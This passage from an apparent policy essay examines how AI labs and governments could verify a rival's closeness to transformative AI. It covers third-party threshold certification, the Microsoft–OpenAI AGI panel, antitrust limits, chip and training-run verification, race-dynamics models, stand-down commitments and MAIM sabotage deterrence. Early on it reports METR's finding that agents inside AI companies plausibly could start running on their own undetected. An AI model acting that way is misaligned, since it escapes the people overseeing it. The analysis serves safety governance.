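Anthropic will probably learn much more from the pilot about OpenAI's conduct than about how close OpenAI is to transformative AI. None of the four organisations is tasked with measuring how capable OpenAI's best model is or how fast its research is going. Transluce describes only one restriction as covering whole models, and it covers the models that a rival knows least about. OpenAI can read an outside estimate of Anthropic's pace, but Anthropic's only similar evidence about OpenAI is the loss record, which OpenAI measured itself.

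### Certifying a threshold

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious people and some, such as facts about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. If a lab explained its methods to prove that it had automated its research, other labs would soon automate theirs too.

A possible answer is for a trusted third party to see the evidence and certify only that the lab has crossed a threshold. It might work like this:

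1. Before any of them is close, the labs agree on a threshold and on tests for it.
2. They choose an evaluator that they all trust, and each gives it the same access to its best internal models and records.
3. The evaluator runs the tests on a fixed schedule, so that nobody can read anything into the date of a visit.
4. For each lab, it publishes only whether the lab has crossed the threshold and how sure it is.

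METR has already done something like the second and third steps. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR received access to each participating company's most capable internal models, along with private information about how the company used AI and how fast it was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved what it could disclose, and METR then published a joint report. It designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) names the four companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

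In early 2026, a small group of people had seen the best internal models of four competing labs at about the same time. They could probably have ranked the models, but their public conclusion was about risk. They said that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start running on their own without anyone knowing.

A certificate would leave some doubt. Suppose an evaluator certifies 90 percent of the labs that have crossed the threshold and wrongly certifies 5 percent of those that have not, giving a certificate a likelihood ratio of 18. A rival that initially saw a 5 percent chance that the lab had crossed the threshold would raise its estimate to 49 percent (odds of 18:19). A second, independent certificate of the same accuracy would raise it to 94 percent. If both evaluators worked from records chosen by the lab, however, their results would not be independent,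 and the second certificate would add much less.

A yes-or-no answer also hides the uncertainty in close cases, which matter most. Anthropic and METR disagreed about the July models, and an evaluator limited to yes or no would have had to pick a side in a close judgement. An answer such as "probably crossed, 60 percent" would be more honest, and more useful to a lab whose own promise depends on a probability.

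Certification can't keep everything secret either. Competitors learn from a bare "yes" that the certified result is possible and worth spending compute on. The evaluator may also leak secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising visitors, limiting what they take away and making them wait before they work for a competitor. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an organisation that held four labs' secrets would be a more attractive target than any one of those labs.

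### The panel that was to verify AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI once agreed to something very similar. Under their long-standing contract, reaching AGI would change what Microsoft was entitled to. In October 2025 they revised it so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first.

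A panel was needed because neither OpenAI nor Microsoft could be trusted to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI stood to save money by declaring it early, and Microsoft stood to lose by agreeing. Under a stand-down commitment, a lab and its rival have much the same conflict of interest, although the rival is not a party to the commitment.

The panel does not seem to have ruled on anything, and the companies do not appear to have named its members. They amended the agreement again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now run until 2030, up to a cap, regardless of its technical progress, so a finding of AGI would no longer stop them. When Brockman said in September that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, his statement therefore had little bearing on the contract. OpenAI does not seem to have formally declared AGI since.

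This is a discouraging precedent, because two companies with good lawyers and billions of dollars at stake removed the question rather than have experts answer it. They may just have wanted a more predictable contract, but anyone drafting a stand-down agreement would also be tempted to replace the AGI condition with a date. The panel also could act only after OpenAI had made a claim. A rival that wants to know whether OpenAI is close needs a panel that can investigate before OpenAI announces anything.

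### Antitrust law

Competing labs could tell each other directly, without a third party, how close they are to transformative AI. In the United States, this could get them sued. The law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts can treat an exchange of private plans as evidence of such an agreement. A lab would want to know what its rival has built and when the rival will release it, and these are among the facts that competition authorities least want competitors to share.

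On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Public statements are weak evidence of a secret deal, since the leaders may share the same view. But the suit shows that even talking about a slowdown carries legal risks.

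Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover talks about safety, while Altman thought safety work need not wait for one. Altman is right about steps a lab can take on its own, such as admitting evaluators, publishing its loss curve or delaying a model. Anthropic and OpenAI have also tested each other's public models and announced their cryptography findings together. But Amodei is right about a joint limit on the pace of development, which is much riskier without a waiver.

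OpenAI's Charter clause falls somewhere between a unilateral decision and an agreement with a competitor. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but it promised to work out the specifics in case-by-case agreements, and an agreement in which one company stops competing with another is close to what antitrust law is meant to prevent.

In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption that let labs discuss safety could also give them cover to fix prices or keep out smaller competitors. Guidance would be quicker and easier to withdraw, but it might not protect the companies from private lawsuits like the one in September.

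An independent evaluator could reduce the antitrust risk, because the labs would not be talking to each other. American regulators used to offer health care companies some protection for sharing information through a third party, as long as the data were more than three months old and combined figures from at least five companies so that none could be identified. They withdrew that guidance in 2023. A threshold certificate would not have met those conditions anyway, because it has to name a lab. Waiting three months to release it could also make it out of date when the leading labs are only a few months apart.

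### Rivals in different countries

A Chinese lab is unlikely to let an American nonprofit's staff work inside it, so rival governments would need other ways to check each other. Scher and Thiergart surveyed these methods and are cautiously hopeful. They argue that many of the best technical methods don't work yet, but that physical access, such as inspections of data centres, can often replace them. Governments that wanted an agreement badly enough could therefore start verifying it before the technology is ready.

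Several verification methods need little new technology. Governments can watch construction by satellite, track chips as they leave the few factories that make them, and encourage whistleblowers. If governments agree to inspections, inspectors can visit declared data centres, count the chips, check serial numbers, interview staff, and install cameras and tamper-evident seals, as nuclear inspectors do. These methods can show how much computing power a country has and whether anybody has moved it.

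It could also be possible fairly soon to check where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip answers using a key that only it holds. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Someone could still extract the key, so the chip has to protect it well.

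Verifying what the chips are doing is harder. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that a developer keep regular snapshots of a model during training, together with a record of the data. An inspector picks some segments of the run at random, repeats them and checks that the results match. If a developer had falsified 1 percent of the segments, an inspector who checked 300 of them would have a chance of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent, of finding at least one falsified segment. In a run of 10,000 segments, that means repeating only 3 percent of the work.

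The method has serious practical problems. The inspector needs access to the model and the data, or to a secure facility that both sides trust. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips. The inspector can check only the runs that the developer declares, so the developer still has to account for all its other chips.

The most ambitious proposals would build the checks into the chips. A secure part of each chip could record the chip's work, or block it from being used without permission in a training run above an agreed size. Inspectors would then have less need to see anyone's secrets, but this is probably years away. Engineers would have to make the secure part resist tampering by a government that owns the chip and can take it apart in a laboratory. Chipmakers would then have to sell enough new chips to replace the millions already in use, or find a way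 to add the checks to old ones.

Even if they work perfectly, checks on chips are better suited to enforcing a limit than to measuring how close a lab is to transformative AI. For example, they could show that a Chinese lab had not trained a model with more than 10^27 operations, but not how good its methods were or how much of its research was done by AI. To learn those things, an American lab would need someone to test the Chinese lab's internal models and talk to its researchers. Both governments would probably let foreign inspectors count chips long before they allowed that kind of access.

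## Whether knowing about rivals makes a race safer

Labs would learn more about their rivals from inspections and embedded evaluators. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) argued in *Racing to the Precipice* that this knowledge can make a race more dangerous, although most people would expect it to make the race safer. Their model is very simple, but anyone who wants labs to watch each other more closely needs to answer their argument.

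### A race in which caution costs speed

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of caution s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

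A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e ("enmity") is how much the team minds losing to a safe rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses caution s, the follower can win only by choosing caution below s − Δ. Its AI would then be safe with a probability just under s − Δ, so that is the most it can get by undercutting the leader. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The follower therefore has no reason to undercut as long as

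s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader can afford caution of at most Δ/e, or full caution if Δ/e is 1 or more.

With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader can exercise caution of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can exercise caution of 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely cautious. But if the teams are level, neither can exercise any caution, however mild their enmity, and disaster is certain.

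The follower never wins in this calculation, and the danger comes from the leader, which cuts its own precautions to stay ahead. So a lab can make a race more dangerous just by being close behind, even if it never builds anything unsafe itself.

### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations: teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

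| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

A higher µ means that capability matters more and skimping on safety matters less.

Ignorance is safest in this model because a team that knows nothing can't tell when cutting corners would change who wins. Cutting corners would add danger in all the cases where the team was going to win anyway, for a small chance of turning a loss into a win.

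A strong team that knows only its own capability can be careful, since it will probably win. Disaster is likely only when the winner is weak, which requires both teams to be weak. When capabilities are public, disaster is likely whenever the two teams are close in capability, even if both are strong. Doubling a large µ cuts the chance that both teams are weak by about three quarters, but the chance that they are close by only about half. Public information is therefore the most dangerous when µ is high. When µ and enmity are both low, it can be safer than private information, as in the third row.

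The first column is no longer realistic. Armstrong and colleagues thought it described AI research in 2013, when groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Labs now measure their own progress constantly, so the useful comparison is between private and public information. In the table, the effect of making capabilities public ranges from a 14-point drop in risk to an 8-point rise. This is a much weaker case for secrecy than the paper's phrase "the curse of too much information" suggests.

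*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that telling cautious people they are behind could make them less cautious. Participants' position in the race and their history with their rivals shaped how often they chose unsafe development. Their own attitudes to risk did not significantly predict that choice once the analysis controlled for those two factors. These were exploratory findings from a game, and a lab's managers have more to lose than the players did.

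### When the leader may still lose

The team with the higher score always wins in this model, which is unrealistic because research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced the certain win with a probability:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

The number m is the race's "decisiveness". With a lead of 0.2, a team wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 77 percent if m is 6 and 98 percent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the original one.

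Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races. In their main example, where enmity is 0.9, this happens when decisiveness (m) is above about 6. Below that, cutting corners gains a team too little to be worth the risk, even against a close rival, and teams that can see they are far behind tend not to do it. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model, similarly finds that a laggard that isn't very capable avoids using a risky technology unless it catches up.

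This is only partly reassuring for stand-down commitments. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive near the end, when people know what they have to build. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, but by 1942 American scientists could forecast fairly well how long the work would take. A lab would have to act on a stand-down commitment late in the race, when public information is most likely to do harm.

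The paper's historical cases suggest that revealing capabilities could either prevent a race or speed one up. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States, which privately believed it was far behind, rapidly built more of its own. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible disclosure might have prevented this race. But when the Soviet Union publicly proved its capability by launching Sputnik, the United States hurried its own satellite programme and launched a satellite four months later.

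These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because its inventors picked them. The missile race also seems to show the harm done by a wrong estimate more than by a missing one, since Americans had an estimate of the number of Soviet missiles and it was far too high.

### What a promise to stop would change

In both models, teams can respond to a rival only by choosing how careful to be. A stand-down commitment such as the one in OpenAI's Charter also gives the follower the option of stopping. If the leader believes the follower will stop, it can be as careful as it likes without worrying about being overtaken.

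With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the payoffs are:

| | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| The follower promises to stop, and does | 1 | 0.5 | 0% |
| The follower promises to stop, but secretly races | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |

Both teams do better if the follower makes the promise and keeps it. But once the leader has slowed down to be careful, the follower can do better still by breaking the promise. A leader that expects this won't slow down, so the promise has no effect.

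The labs therefore need to know which of them is ahead, so that they know which should stop, and the leader needs to be able to check that the follower has really stopped. Knowing a rival's position was dangerous when the follower could only undercut the leader, but here it is necessary for making the race safe.

A third lab weakens the result considerably. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.2 ahead of the second lab and 0.3 ahead of the third. If the second lab stops competing, the leader can raise its caution only from 0.2 to 0.3, and the chance of disaster falls from 80 to 70 percent. This is a good argument for the other half of OpenAI's promise, to assist the rival. If the second lab's help put the leader another 0.2 ahead of the third, the chance would fall to 50 percent.

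The calculation also assumes that the leader understands the danger and wants to avoid it. A reckless leader might use its new freedom to go faster, which is presumably why the Charter covers only safety-conscious rivals.

The follower may want something in return for stopping. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards for being first are high, whether it works depends on the size of the gap between the two. Labs negotiating one would need a fairly good estimate of that gap.

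### Seeing a rival slow down

Both labs could also slow down together without either giving up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Racing to Ruin* that Armstrong and colleagues' model can't represent this, because its teams choose only once and never react to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms keep developing the technology until they decide to stop for good, and the risk of disaster grows as it advances.

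If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both will stop once the risk passes a certain level, because each knows the other will follow. If they find out too slowly, a firm that stops falls behind while its rival keeps adding to the risk, so both may race until there is a disaster.

Faster news about a rival does not always make a race safer, though. When each firm is moderately confident that the other is sensible, a small improvement in monitoring can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. Further improvement removes the temptation, because a firm can then expect its rival to respond quickly if it stops.

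A second model, in Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, is closer to what Amodei and others have proposed. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and two firms can either keep pace with it or race ahead. Each sees the other's progress only after a delay, as when labs use models internally before releasing them. A firm that cheats can build up a lead during the delay:

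hidden lead = delay × (1 − speed of safety research)

If safety research advances at half the fastest rate at which a firm can develop AI, and labs keep their models private for six months, a lab that cheats can gain the equivalent of three months of full-speed work. With a one-month delay, it can gain only two weeks.

How much it helps firms to see rivals' progress quickly depends on how dangerous racing is. If racing adds little danger compared with its profits, firms won't pace themselves however much they can see. If it is dangerous enough, they can pace themselves even when they see rivals' progress only after a long delay. Between those levels, pacing works only if the delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten it by tracking progress inside the labs.

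Even then, the firms may race, because a firm that expects its rival to race may do best to race too. The model also assumes that both firms agree on how dangerous racing is, which real labs do not. Still, it supports distinguishing evidence that a rival is close, which can make a lab cut corners, from evidence that the rival is keeping to a limit, which gives the lab a reason not to. This distinction is easy to miss in the older work.

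### Two ways to be wrong

A lab with a stand-down commitment can make two opposite mistakes. It can stand down for a rival that isn't close, or race against one that is. If C is the cost of standing down needlessly and M is the cost of racing when it should have stopped, the lab should stand down when the probability that the condition holds is above

C / (C + M)

The last column below gives the likelihood ratio that a lab would need to reach this threshold if it started at 5 percent.

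| Cost of wrongly racing (M) | Stand down above | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| The same as C | 50% | 19 |
| 4 times C | 20% | 4.75 |
| 9 times C | 10% | 2.1 |

A lab that stands down needlessly could lose its customers and many of its staff. Everyone else could suffer too if a careful lab leaves the race years too early and a careless one takes its place. But a needless pause, unlike a catastrophe, can often be reversed by restarting the work.

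M is still finite, because it includes only the harm that standing down would have prevented, which was 10 percentage points of risk in the example with three labs. If the rival is careless, standing down may not prevent any harm.

The lab also bears nearly all of C but shares M with the rest of the world. If M is nine times C but the lab counts only a tenth of M, its threshold rises from 10 percent to 53 percent. The lab could sincerely believe it was being reasonable and still demand far too much proof. This is a reason to set the standard in advance and not leave it entirely to the lab.

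How much evidence a lab needs should also depend on what it plans to do. A lab might offer its rival talks, or hold back a training run, if it sees a 10 percent chance that the rival is close. It should want much better evidence before it hands over its methods, because it can't take them back.

Without a promise to stop, overestimating a rival can instead speed up a race. The false belief that Germany was close to a bomb made the Americans work faster. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that Einstein later wrote he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail.

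### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Governments might attack a rival that seems close to transformative AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) based a theory of deterrence on this threat and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. In their account, if one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, at first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually with missiles. The expectation of sabotage should deter every state from trying.

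States would then have to know when a rival was getting close to superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that they can't know this reliably enough, for four reasons:

- Chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much.
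- A breakthrough could come too fast for spies to notice and governments to respond.
- Many labs, often with several sites each, are hard to watch at once.
- The spying needed to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal its technology, and could itself provoke a conflict.

Arnold gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling chips and order sabotage, even though China is only preparing a national cloud service. The opposite mistake would be to miss a new kind of model and let China reach superintelligence first. Fear of being attacked could also lead either side to strike first.

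The difficulty of judging labs from their chips supports his first reason well. His main example, DeepSeek's R1, is less convincing because the company had published so much beforehand. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also doubts that great powers could identify the critical threshold in time. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that the proposal's red lines are unclear and hard to monitor, and that sabotage might not stop a determined rival.

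In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that poor visibility is a problem for any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, because states that can't see what their rivals are doing may attack too early. They argue that MAIM would at least give these states a ladder of smaller responses to try first, along with talks about red lines and ways to verify what each side is doing. They also think there would be time to react. They would treat fully autonomous AI research as a red line, and they say most projections put superintelligence months to years after that point.

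They are right that abandoning MAIM wouldn't make rivals easier to observe. But their reply doesn't show that states could observe rivals well enough to use it. METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, with the company's cooperation, and still couldn't say precisely how much its research had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would have to make a similar judgement from outside, and a state might have to decide whether to attack based on it. Smaller responses help only if the state on the receiving end recognises them as warnings rather than the start of a war.

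MAIM also gives states a stronger reason to hide their progress, because a state that seems close to transformative AI risks being attacked. Under a promise like OpenAI's, a rival gains by seeming close and careful, since others will then stop competing and help it. Arnold expects states under MAIM to spread false information to look further behind than they are, so the evidence would probably be least reliable when a government most needed it.

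Barnett and Scher point out that labs would have to be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists, but open enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them. Most safety experts recommend that labs protect themselves well against foreign spies, but this would also make it harder for a frightened government to find out that a lab posed no threat.
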